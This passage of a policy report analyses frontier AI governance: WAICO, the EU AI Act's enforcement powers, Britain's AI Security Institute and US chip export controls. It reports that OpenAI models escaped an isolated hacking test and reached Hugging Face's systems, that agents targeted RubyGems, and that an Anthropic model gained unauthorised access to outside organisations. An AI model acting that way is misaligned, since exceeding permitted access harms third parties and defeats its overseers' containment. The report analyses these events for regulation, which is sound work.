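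The offer is attractive because most countries have no frontier laboratory, and many find American models expensive or fear losing access to them. Johanna Costigan, also writing for DigiChina, thinks that Chinese promises of inclusion carry weight in these countries, regardless of how they sound in Washington. She doubts that Beijing would honour its talk of diversity when its own politics are at stake, and cites Taiwan, which is building a language model on local data to depend less on Chinese ones. Schaefer says that China's earlier attempts to found technology organisations have had little success, and wants to see a broader range of members before she is convinced.

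The Strategist is harsher, arguing that China would use WAICO to export illiberal rules that ignore human rights. The agreement is too new to have produced rules that anyone could judge, but China's domestic filing system sets pass marks for political answers, and Chinese officials could propose similar requirements when testing standards are discussed. The Strategist also argues that Beijing favours openness because it still needs foreign chips, talent and research. This is plausible but proves less than it seems to, since a poor country may have the same interest in openness.

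When explaining the revised export catalogue, the Commerce Ministry also promised "more convenience and support" for exports of technology that WAICO members need for training, sharing and joint rule-making, as Xie and Huang (2026) reported for Xinhua in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*. WAICO membership could therefore make controlled Chinese technology easier to get. The "Chips for Peace" proposal would also favour members, but only if they regulated frontier AI at home. Neither Xi's speech nor the ministry's statement attaches such a condition to WAICO.

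## Europe and the United Kingdom: a safety law that leaves national security out

China deals with frontier risks mostly through advice, while the European Union has a binding law, the AI Act. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024 and sets duties for the developers of the most capable models. It also applies to companies outside the EU that put a model on the European market, as the European Commission's *Scope and objectives* explains, so many of the developers it binds are American. The Act exempts AI systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. Britain, which has left the EU, has no comparable law and relies on a government institute that tests models by agreement with their developers.

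### The 10^25 threshold

The strictest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The legal definition, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, covers risks that arise from the abilities of the most capable models and can spread widely, harming public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A model that could help criminals shut down hospitals fits this definition, even though the Act leaves national security out.

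Officials can't measure such a risk directly, so the Act starts from the amount of computation used in training. Under the amended text in the European Commission's *Article 51*, a model is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, or basic arithmetic steps. The Commission says the threshold is meant to catch models that match or exceed the most advanced ones so far.

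The developer of a model above the threshold may contest the presumption by showing that the model's abilities pose no systemic risk, according to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025). The Commission, the EU's executive, may also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientists. The European Commission's *General FAQ* confirms that the extra duties also cover open-source models with systemic risk.

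A fixed computation threshold will become less effective as algorithms improve. In *Sovereign by necessity?*, University of Surrey researchers Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer could match a 2024 model two years later with an eighth of the computation. The Commission can change the threshold, and because it wants to cover the most advanced models of the day, it may accept that models with older abilities fall below it. But a model that can break into a hospital's network is still dangerous after more advanced models appear.

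### Duties and dates

Developers of these models must notify the Commission while still developing them. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* sets out their other duties under that article, which are to evaluate the model, assess and reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack. The last duty is a security measure within a safety law. It protects the weights from theft but doesn't stop the company from selling to lawful customers of any nationality.

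A voluntary Code of Practice gives companies a way to show that they comply. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, X has signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta has not signed. Companies that don't sign can expect more requests for information.

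The EU amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). It postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The recitals of the European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) give late technical standards and slow preparation by national authorities as the reasons. The omnibus did not delay the duties on frontier models or the power to enforce them. Most of the dates below come from the amended *Article 113*, and the information on extra time for older models comes from Stieffatre's *AI Act obligations officially enter into force in EU*.

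| Date | What begins to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on certain AI practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models, without fines |
| 2 August 2026 | Enforcement powers and fines for general-purpose models |
| 2 December 2026 | Added bans on AI that makes non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
| August 2027 | Duties for models on the market before August 2025 |
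| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover |

### From an incident to a recall

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several of its most capable models, with reduced safeguards, in an environment it believed was isolated. The models obtained credentials, found a previously unknown software flaw and reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Many news outlets ran headlines saying the models had gone rogue. Woodward and Rogoyski reject that description because it draws attention away from the people who switched off the safeguards and failed to isolate the test environment.

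Under the Act, the developer must act first by reporting a serious incident and possible remedies to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces the model rules. The Act requires this "without undue delay" but sets no number of days. The Code of Practice gives signatories five days to send a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach, and two days if a model has seriously disrupted critical infrastructure.

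OpenAI reported the Hugging Face intrusion but filed no formal report on an earlier incident in May, when its agents targeted RubyGems, an online software registry. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that independent security researchers made the RubyGems case public in September and alleged that the agents had tried to exploit a security flaw. OpenAI replied that the agents had done harmless tasks and collected public information, and that it could not confirm the allegation. The Act is vague about how serious an incident must be to require a report, and the developer makes the first judgement, so the AI Office may never hear of borderline cases.

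The second step is a demand for documents under Article 91. The AI Office could not compel an answer in July because its powers began on 2 August. It sent its first formal requests on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic had received requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the requests concerned the Hugging Face intrusion and a case in which an Anthropic model gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organisations. The companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but the AI Office judged those documents insufficient.

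If the answers are insufficient too, or the scientific panel raises an alert, the AI Office can test the model itself under Article 92. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets officials ask for the source code, the weights and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. They may also tell the company to turn off any logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. The Commission sets the deadline for access in each decision. It can appoint outside experts, but must consider whether they have had contracts with an AI developer in the previous 12 months. RUSI noted in June that laboratories were reluctant to give the AI Office access because it is a regulator; since August, a refusal can lead to a fine.

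Article 93 lets the Commission request mitigation if its evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk. The Commission can also request that the developer restrict the model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. Oddly, the condition of serious concern in the European Commission's *Article 93* applies only to mitigation. A recall need only be "necessary and appropriate". Before the Commission makes any such request, the AI Office may open a structured dialogue with the developer. If the developer offers sufficient safeguards, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

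If the Commission sees an apparent infringement and an urgent risk of serious damage, it can act faster by ordering interim measures before it opens formal proceedings. These can include keeping a model off the market. Fines take longer because the Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings, give it access to the documents behind them, and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The maximum fine is 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel or change a fine.

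There is no deadline for a recall after an incident. The European Commission calls technical talks with developers its "first tool of choice" and reserves its formal powers for when talks are not enough. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, uses the EU's law on large online platforms as a precedent. The Commission opened cases against several platforms within months of that law taking effect, but none of these early cases led to a fine in the first year.

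### Does the Act cover a test that goes wrong?

Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree about whether the Act applies to the summer's incidents. The Act exempts research, development and prototyping before a system or model reaches the market. OpenAI's models escaped from an internal test, so a company could argue that the AI Office has no jurisdiction. But Article 55 requires developers to reduce risks that may stem from "the development" of a model as well as from its sale or use, which supports the view that the Act applies.

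Hannes Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident but that the duty may not cover future incidents. The hardest case would be a model that a company uses only in its own laboratory. Recalling such a model would achieve nothing, since it was never on the market. China's filing rules have a similar gap. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that regulators everywhere pay too much attention to the terms of release and too little to how companies contain the models they run.

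Staffing also limits what the AI Office can do. A Commission official told Soares in July that the office had 145 employees, including 38 in the AI safety team and 34 in regulation and compliance. The Commission has asked for 38 more employees. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, a group that wants the powers used early, would focus the staff on the few companies with the most capable models. That seems sensible, because an evaluation with full access to a frontier model could occupy a large part of the safety team.

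### The national security exclusion

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whoever carries out the activity (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 2*). A private contractor that runs a surveillance system for an intelligence agency is therefore as exempt as the agency.

Governments wanted this wording because they had lost in court. In 2020 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in *La Quadrature du Net*, a case about telephone and internet data, that the national security exception covers only what the state does by itself. A government that imposes duties on private companies must follow EU law even when its aim is national security. The legal scholar Plixavra Vogiatzoglou recounts in *The AI Act National Security Exception* (Verfassungsblog, 2024) that member states tried to get round the ruling in 2021 with a broad exception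 in a draft privacy law. Almost the same words then went into the AI Act.

The official justification is Article 4(2) of the EU treaty, which makes national security the sole responsibility of each member state. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24* adds that public international law is the better framework for military AI. Civil society groups, including the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law and the European Disability Forum, fear that governments will stretch the exclusion to cover border control and other police work. Member states have no common definition of national security, and Vogiatzoglou cites the Pegasus spyware scandal as a case in which governments used the term to avoid scrutiny.

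The treaty argument is a good one about who may legislate, but it doesn't address the critics' main worry, because leaving a subject to 27 governments does not oblige any of them to write rules for it. The court considered the same clause in 2020 and still applied EU law to private companies, so it may one day narrow the exclusion.

Other laws limit what the exclusion can do. Data protection law still applies if an agency's system uses personal data from private companies, and the European Convention on Human Rights has no general exemption for national security. The exclusion also covers only systems used "exclusively" for national security. If the police use the same system for ordinary crime, it has to comply with the Act, so a supplier to both police and intelligence agencies would need two versions. Vogiatzoglou doubts that many companies will find making both profitable and suspects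 that the exclusion is more an assertion of power than a practical tool.

The exclusion is even narrower for frontier models, because it mentions AI systems but not general-purpose models. On a plain reading, a company that sells a model to the public keeps all its Article 55 duties when an army also buys access, while the targeting software the army builds on the model is exempt.

### Britain renames its institute

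The United Kingdom has no general AI statute. Regulators of medicine, finance and other fields apply their existing laws to AI, and frontier developers have no British equivalent of Article 55. The government's technical expertise is in an institute it founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The institute cannot demand access to models, so it depends on developers to grant access voluntarily.

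On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. His department said the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a team on criminal misuse, shared with the Home Office, and was to work with the defence ministry's scientists. The department also said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle nevertheless said that the institute's work would not change.

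The institute stopped working on bias when it was renamed, and this was a real change. A model that rejects job applicants because of their accent harms people without threatening the state. The case that security has displaced safety altogether is much weaker. The institute was already testing for dangerous abilities under its old name, and in July 2025 it announced a £15 million research programme on alignment, which is a safety problem.

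The institute's recent tests are useful to both safety and security officials. In July 2026 the institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, assessed Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, they had it attempt a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 typically reached step 17, while the leading American models averaged 28.5 steps. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models, although the testers had disabled some of the closed models' safeguards. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. British ministers can publish such a result, but no AI statute lets them make the developer change anything.

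### When access becomes a security question

In June 2026 a US order against foreign access led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide, and European users lost them without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that the French president, Emmanuel Macron, publicly warned that Europe's governments could not rely on a model that someone might turn off overnight. Neither the AI Act nor British law offered a remedy, because a safety regulator can take a model off the market but can't make a foreign company supply one.

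Woodward and Rogoyski consider this a matter of security as well as commerce because defenders increasingly use frontier models to find and repair flaws. The United States and China have about 90 percent of the computing power for frontier AI, and all 50 top-ranked models come from those two countries. A country could therefore lose the best tools for defence while attackers still have something nearly as good, either by using open-weight models or by registering accounts under false names. Woodward and Rogoyski admit that the danger is mostly in the future, since most successful intrusions still exploit unpatched systems and weak passwords.

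The closest precedent is satellite navigation. The United States kept the ability to deny access to the GPS signal in a crisis, and Europe built its own system, Galileo, because even after decades of alliance it did not consider Washington's promise quite enough. But Europe could build Galileo once and then maintain it, whereas the cost of matching the most advanced AI rises every year.

For this reason, the authors do not recommend a national copy of the frontier laboratories. Their strategy has several layers:

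1. Governments negotiate guarantees of access, with published criteria for any restriction, advance consultation and exceptions for allies.
2. They run capable models for government and critical infrastructure in data centres under their own control, which the authors call sovereignty at the level of inference.
3. They keep local copies of open-weight models and regularly practise switching to them.
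4. Smaller countries share computing centres.
5. States train AI specialists and give them reasons to stay.
6. They keep paying for basic cybersecurity, which for a poor country almost certainly buys more protection today than training a model would.

The second layer would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, by the paper's rough estimate. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language would cost less than ten million. The third layer is harder than it looks. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run Kimi K3, so a government that has only the weights has no fallback. The supply of new open models is also uncertain. In July 2026, the US government was reported to be considering limits on Chinese open-weight models, and the Chinese government could hold back future ones.

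Britain already follows much of this plan. It has promised £2 billion to expand public computing twentyfold by 2030 and has a £500 million fund for domestic AI firms. British companies are building an open-weight national model. The country's main AI supercomputer, Isambard-AI, draws about 5 megawatts, while one frontier training cluster draws 25 to 35 times as much. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that Britain's remaining exposure is mainly diplomatic, because no amount of British computing guarantees access to an American model.

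### Europe's sovereignty proposals and their cost

The Commission responded with the European Technological Sovereignty Package of 2026. RUSI highlights its open-source strategy, which includes "EU-grown tools" for AI, and its proposed Cloud and AI Development Act, which would expand the infrastructure behind frontier models. In a plan from April 2025, the Commission had set a goal of at least tripling the EU's data centre capacity within five to seven years. A separate programme, InvestAI, is meant to raise €200 billion and start four or five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 AI chips each.

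Cost is the obvious objection. According to Epoch AI figures cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, the cost of a frontier model's final training run has grown about 3.5 times a year since 2020 and, on that trend, will exceed a billion dollars by 2027. One American data centre, Colossus 2, already has some 550,000 chips, more than four planned gigafactories would have together. European industry also pays roughly twice the American price for electricity.

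The money might not buy much independence either, because Europe would have to import the chips for its gigafactories. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, found that about 70 percent of the national AI projects it tracked had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American. Countries that build data centres to avoid American cloud companies often still rely on American chips. This is a strong argument against a European frontier model as the main response, but a much weaker one against the cheaper layers, since a hospital that loses its American model can keep working with last year's open model on a local server.

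Some critics think the concern is exaggerated because American AI companies need foreign customers and Anthropic restored one of its two models to users abroad within weeks. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown it works. They acknowledge that they are generalising from a single case, but a fallback that costs a few tens of millions is reasonable insurance even if a second cut-off is unlikely.

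Dependence on US models also makes the AI Act harder to enforce. A recall, like a US order, would take a model away from European banks and hospitals that rely on it for defence, so the AI Office will hesitate to use its strongest power. With a tested fallback in place, it could order a recall without leaving them undefended. The US government may also retaliate. When the Commission announced in July 2026 that it would fine Google €890 million under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned of "a very big price".

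## US controls on AI chips, 2022 to 2026

The US controls on AI chips limit how much computing power developers in certain countries, above all China, can obtain. They do not require anyone to test a model or report an incident. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has rewritten the controls several times since October 2022, and the official reasons for them have shifted from weapons and surveillance towards keeping the United States ahead in AI.

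### October 2022: weapons and surveillance

The Bureau of Industry and Security set out the original case for the controls in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). The agency said China was using advanced computers to speed up military decisions and logistics, run autonomous systems for radar and jamming, design nuclear weapons and hypersonic missiles, and track its own citizens. The rule required exporters to get a licence to send the most powerful chips, or computers containing them, to China, and officials would normally refuse it. It also covered chipmaking equipment, to keep China from producing similar chips at home.

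As evidence, BIS pointed to 28 Chinese organisations that it had blacklisted between 2015 and 2021. It linked four of them to supercomputers that it believed China used for work on nuclear explosives. Earlier controls on Americans' work for foreign weapons programmes generally applied only if the person knew of the forbidden use. BIS argued that China's policy of removing barriers between civilian research and the defence industry, known as "military-civil fusion", weakened those controls by making forbidden uses harder to recognise. This is a fair point about enforcement, but it also means that a Chinese hospital cannot get a chip just by showing that it treats patients.

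BIS issued the controls quickly and invited public comments only afterwards. It declined to use the 2018 export control act's procedure for emerging technologies, which takes public comments first, because of what it called the "urgent need" to counter China. The act also exempts export rules from the usual court review of agency decisions, so a company that thinks a threshold is irrational has few ways to object other than submitting a comment.

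The new licence requirement for chips did not apply to deemed exports. The rule was aimed at hardware crossing a border, so it mostly did not affect Chinese engineers in American companies.

### October 2023: how a threshold works

The 2022 rule covered a chip only if it was fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, soon offered Chinese customers the A800, a version of its A100 with the same arithmetic speed but slower data exchange. BIS closed this gap a year later. It said chips below the old limits were "still useful for training advanced AI with military applications", as quoted in Export Compliance Daily.

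The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) repeats the military reasons and adds that national security requires American leadership in science and technology. It drops connection speed as a measure and uses two others.

The first is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second × bit length

A multiply-accumulate operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a third, which is most of what a chip does when it trains or runs a model. The bit length is the number of binary digits used for each number. Chips process shorter numbers faster but less precisely, so multiplying speed by bit length makes performance at different lengths comparable. If a chip works at several lengths, the highest result counts.

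Chipmakers already count each multiply-accumulate as two operations in their data sheets, so TPP is the advertised speed times the bit length. The rule uses the ordinary, "dense" speed, not the doubled speed that Nvidia often advertises for data in which many values are zero.

The second measure is performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip's silicon in square millimetres. Without it, a designer could split a forbidden chip into several smaller ones, each under the TPP limit, for the customer to recombine.

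A chip falls into the strictest category if its TPP is at least 4,800, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density at least 5.92. Nvidia's published specifications give these results:

| Chip | Dense 16-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | TPP | Compared with 4,800 | Silicon area (mm²) | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 312 × 16 = 4,992 | 4% above | 826 | 6.0 |
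| H100 | 989.5 | 989.5 × 16 = 15,832 | 3.3 times the limit | 814 | 19.4 |
| H20 | 148 | 148 × 16 = 2,368 | About half | 814 | 2.9 |

The H100 figures are for its fastest version, and the H20's density assumes that it uses the same piece of silicon as the H100.

Below the strictest category is a second one for data-centre chips, which covers those with a TPP of at least 2,400 and a density of at least 1.6, or a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the 2023 rule to fall just below both thresholds. Its TPP is 32 points too low for the first, and its density is 0.3 too low for the second. Any published threshold gives companies a reason to design chips just below it, but secret criteria would be worse for everyone who has to obey them.

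The more serious problem is that TPP does not measure memory, which often limits performance when a company runs a finished model for its users. The H20 has less than a sixth of the H100's TPP, but it has more memory and reads it faster, so it comes much closer to the H100 on that work. In April 2025 the government used an is-informed letter to close this gap in the published rule. The letter told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20 or any other chip with the same memory or connection speed.

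The 2023 rule also covered several dozen countries besides China, and Chinese-owned companies anywhere. Officials would presume approval for buyers in most of the added countries. Companies had complained that only a few specialists could understand the 2022 rule, and some asked for a long delay before new rules took effect. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that six months' notice in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile equipment. Safety regulators rarely face this drawback of consultation, because a developer usually cannot avoid a testing duty by stockpiling.

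### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, a week before President Joe Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its licensing requirements to the whole world. Its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) gives broader reasons than the earlier rules. BIS wrote that AI could support cyberattacks, assist mass surveillance and help untrained people make chemical or biological weapons, and that Chinese companies had used foreign subsidiaries to buy controlled chips. It also argued that the United States had to stay ahead in AI, and that this meant selling abroad under the right conditions.

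The rule sorted countries into tiers. Eighteen close partners, including Britain and Japan, faced few limits. Countries under a US arms embargo, including China, could expect refusal. Most others, including EU members such as Poland, each got a quota of 790 million TPP up to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. Trusted companies had ways to get more.

BIS also put model weights under export control for the first time. The control covered only closed-weight models trained with 10^26 operations or more, ten times the threshold at which the EU's AI Act presumes systemic risk. A developer has to evaluate a model above the EU threshold and reduce its risks, while it would have needed a licence to store the weights of a model above the US threshold abroad. The rule did not restrict ordinary use of a model over the internet. The first control on access to a model came in June 2026.

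This rule had more to do with dangerous AI than any other chip rule. BIS quoted a presidential memorandum warning that harm could occur "without malicious intent" if systems lacked protections. But the remedy was secure storage and careful choice of customers, which would have done nothing to stop an American company from selling an untested model in the United States.

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. Days before the deadline, the new Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, saying it would stifle American innovation and offend dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. Industry and allied governments had also protested, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts. BIS promised a replacement but did not formally repeal the rule until November 2026. For eighteen months, the worldwide licensing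 system remained in the regulations even though officials had said they would ignore it, and lawyers could not be sure which of its clauses still mattered.

### January 2026: licences for the H200

In 2023, US officials would have presumed that they should deny a licence to export a chip with the H100's total processing performance (TPP) to China. On 15 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced that presumption with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. Nvidia's H200, which has the same TPP as the H100 but faster memory, qualifies easily. AMD's MI325X also qualifies, though its TPP of about 20,900 is just under the limit.

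The exporter must show that the sale will not delay American customers' orders or take factory capacity from chips for the United States. Shipments of a chip to China may not exceed half of that chip's shipments to American customers. The Chinese buyer must screen its users and identify remote customers in countries such as Russia and Iran. An independent American laboratory must test the chips in the United States before they leave.

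The official reason for the rule was to secure "the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI. The rule still forbids sales for military use, but most of its conditions are about supply. Reserving chips for American buyers protects a lead, which a government may reasonably want, but it does not make the chips that reach China any safer.

The rule also treats locations oddly. A Chinese company may now get H200s in Shanghai after an individual review, but officials will presume refusal if it wants them for a data centre in Malaysia. Yet the Chinese army could get at chips in Shanghai far more easily, and American inspectors could more easily visit those in Malaysia. Officials will also presume refusal if the chips travel to China from a third country without passing through the United States. A laboratory in Taiwan, where the chips are made, could check their speed as well as one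 in America, so the detour makes more sense as a way to collect money.

### November 2026: chips in somebody else's data centre

Until late 2026, Chinese companies that could not buy a chip could often rent remote access to one in Malaysia or Singapore. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), BIS decided in 2009 that supplying computing power over the internet was not an export, and confirmed this in 2014.

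A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 narrows this exemption. A seller now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China or another arms-embargoed country. The requirement also applies if a data centre takes on such customers later. Existing suppliers have 90 days to obtain a licence, and the public may comment until 19 January 2027.

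Twelve million TPP is about 760 H100s. If these ran for a year at 40 percent of their top speed, a reasonable rate for training, they would perform roughly 10^25 operations. One data centre at the limit could therefore train a model at the EU's threshold in a year, but would need about ten years to reach the 10^26 operations of the abandoned control on model weights. The limit is strict enough to hinder frontier training, but it restricts the use of models much less, since a Chinese customer could rent several times the 64 chips recommended for running Kimi K3 without coming near it.

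A company might also try to rent 700 chips in each of several places. According to Morrison Foerster, BIS adds up the chips in "linked" data centres, which share work and data as a single system, but counts unlinked ones separately. Unlinked data centres would be awkward for training one large model but suitable for generating training data or running many small experiments.

BIS also brought back a small part of the Diffusion Rule. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence because of a "higher-than-normal risk" that the chips will go elsewhere. Qualifying American-owned buyers in those countries are exempt, subject to reporting.

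The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) says in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that it aims to stop companies from getting round existing controls through data centres in third countries. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes a broader aim from the rule itself, which is to make it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models with American chips. In 2022 BIS had justified its controls by describing how Chinese military commanders might use computers, but by 2026 it treated the training of an advanced model by a Chinese company as sufficient reason for restrictions.

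In an unusual detail, BIS's press release describes the agency's own rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* suggested that the rule could help the Commerce Department fend off criticism, much of which concerned a company called Megaspeed.

### The Megaspeed investigation

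Megaspeed International, a Singapore company, rents out computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia to customers that include Chinese companies. American officials suspect it of diverting advanced Nvidia chips to China. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia. The Information has put Nvidia sales to China linked to Megaspeed's former head, Alice Huang, at more than $7 billion.

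*Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (Associated Press, published by ABC News, 2026) gives the official chronology. The Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents inspected the company's sites with the Singapore police. The Justice Department then took over the investigation, which became criminal. Singapore has confirmed that it is also investigating possible false declarations about servers that went through Singapore to Malaysia. In November 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned after scrutiny of his ties to Alice Huang.

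Under BIS's long-standing view, renting chips in Malaysia to a Chinese company was not an export, although BIS now makes claims about past deployments that Morrison Foerster considers contestable. Secretly moving the chips to China, by contrast, would have broken the rules at any time since 2022. The public record does not yet show how many chips, if any, were moved there, so the billions of dollars measure what passed through one customer and are only an upper limit on what it could have diverted.

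Even so, to enforce its controls in the Megaspeed case, the US government needed Nvidia's own records to trace the chips, and Nvidia had little commercial reason to doubt so large a customer. The Diffusion Rule would have required a licence officer to review the sales, but too late for most of them, since companies did not have to comply until a month before Nvidia stopped supplying Megaspeed.

Supporters of the controls reply that some smuggling occurs under every embargo. Smuggled chips cost more, arrive late and come without the maker's support, and a developer needs thousands of them in one place to train a frontier model. This is a good answer to small-scale smuggling, but a weaker one if a single intermediary could buy billions of dollars' worth of chips.

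### Military use, a lead and time for safety

BIS first justified the controls on military grounds. The United States may one day fight China over Taiwan, so it has a straightforward reason not to sell China the computers for planning that war. Critics object that an army needs far fewer chips to use a model than a company needs to train one, and that China's army can download the same open-weight models as everyone else. Controls on large clusters restrict the Chinese laboratories that produce those models and affect the army only through them. Supporters say this is the intention, because the army will depend on whatever the laboratories can make.

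A second argument is that restricting a rival's supply of chips lengthens the American lead in AI generally. This argument doesn't depend on any particular military use, so it is harder to test. It is also more flexible, because almost any useful export could help a rival catch up sooner.

Some people who care mainly about AI safety support the controls for a different reason. They argue that developers with a large lead can use some of that time to test their models and fix the problems they find, while developers with a rival a few weeks behind may feel unable to stop. This reasoning is sound but incomplete, because it depends on developers choosing to use the time that way. None of the chip rules requires American companies to do so, and a company can use its whole lead to build the next model faster without breaking any of them.

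Chips could also be a point of oversight, since officials can count them and only a few companies can make the best ones. BIS has begun to use them this way. Exporters must now submit chips for testing and name remote users, and data centres must find out who owns their customers. A government could also ask what customers intend to train and whether anyone will test the result, which is roughly what "Chips for Peace" proposes. So far the questions have been about nationality and ownership, and no one has added a safety rule, though the existing checks would suit one quite well.

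### Self-reliance, cooperation and poor proxies

In the comments on the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on a constituent's warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would replace those of American companies. The Chinese government's later push for domestic AI chips fits that warning. Chinese orders from Chinese designers fund better chips the next year, and once China no longer needs American chips, the United States can't gain leverage by withholding them or attaching conditions to their sale.

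Defenders of the controls reply that China had been subsidising its chip industry for years before 2022 and would have continued anyway, and that controls on manufacturing equipment make it harder to turn that money into chips. Both sides are probably right about different periods. The controls hurt China most while its domestic chips are scarce and poor, but they also give it more reason to make more and better ones. Anyone who defends the controls as a way to gain time should therefore be able to explain what that time would be used for.

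Critics also worry that the controls harm cooperation on safety, because it is hard to ask Chinese laboratories to share details of a dangerous failure while treating their progress as the danger. The dispute even appears in TC260's safety framework. But Washington and Beijing set up their AI dialogue in September 2026 while the controls were in force, so the controls have evidently not made cooperation impossible. Outsiders cannot easily tell whether the controls have made it shallower.

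Computing power is also a crude measure of danger. A clinic in Vietnam needs a licence, though probably an easy one to get, for a chip that a criminal in Texas can rent by the hour. Chip limits don't distinguish laboratories that test their models carefully from those that don't, and like the EU's threshold, they become less accurate as algorithms improve. Officials defend using computing power because they can check it before a model exists, when dangerous abilities can't yet be tested. This is a reasonable argument for using it as a first filter, but not for treating everything below the limit as safe or everything above it as a threat.

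### The gap at the end of 2026

If the controls worked as intended, Chinese models should trail American ones by a useful margin. Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) uses benchmark scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis to compare open-weight (downloadable) models with the best closed models on sale. The leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found a gap of six to seven months in hacking ability, but it came out a week before Kimi K3.1 Pro.

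Three months is a short time to prepare hospitals and banks for a new class of attack, let alone to solve a hard problem in alignment. Still, the figures are not quite enough to conclude that the controls have failed.

These comparisons set open models against closed ones, and access to chips explains only part of the difference. Raschka puts the best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, about six months behind the frontier. Amazon can buy as many chips as it can pay for, yet its model still trails that of the Chinese company Moonshot. Some of the Chinese success must therefore come from skill, the decision to release strong models openly, or training on American models' answers.

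The comparison also leaves out unreleased models, so the gap between the best laboratories may be larger than the gap between their products. Chinese developers trained on chips that they bought before the rules tightened, on chips such as the H20 that Nvidia designed to comply, on rented machines and perhaps on smuggled ones. Nobody knows whether the gap would have been zero without the controls or the same three months.

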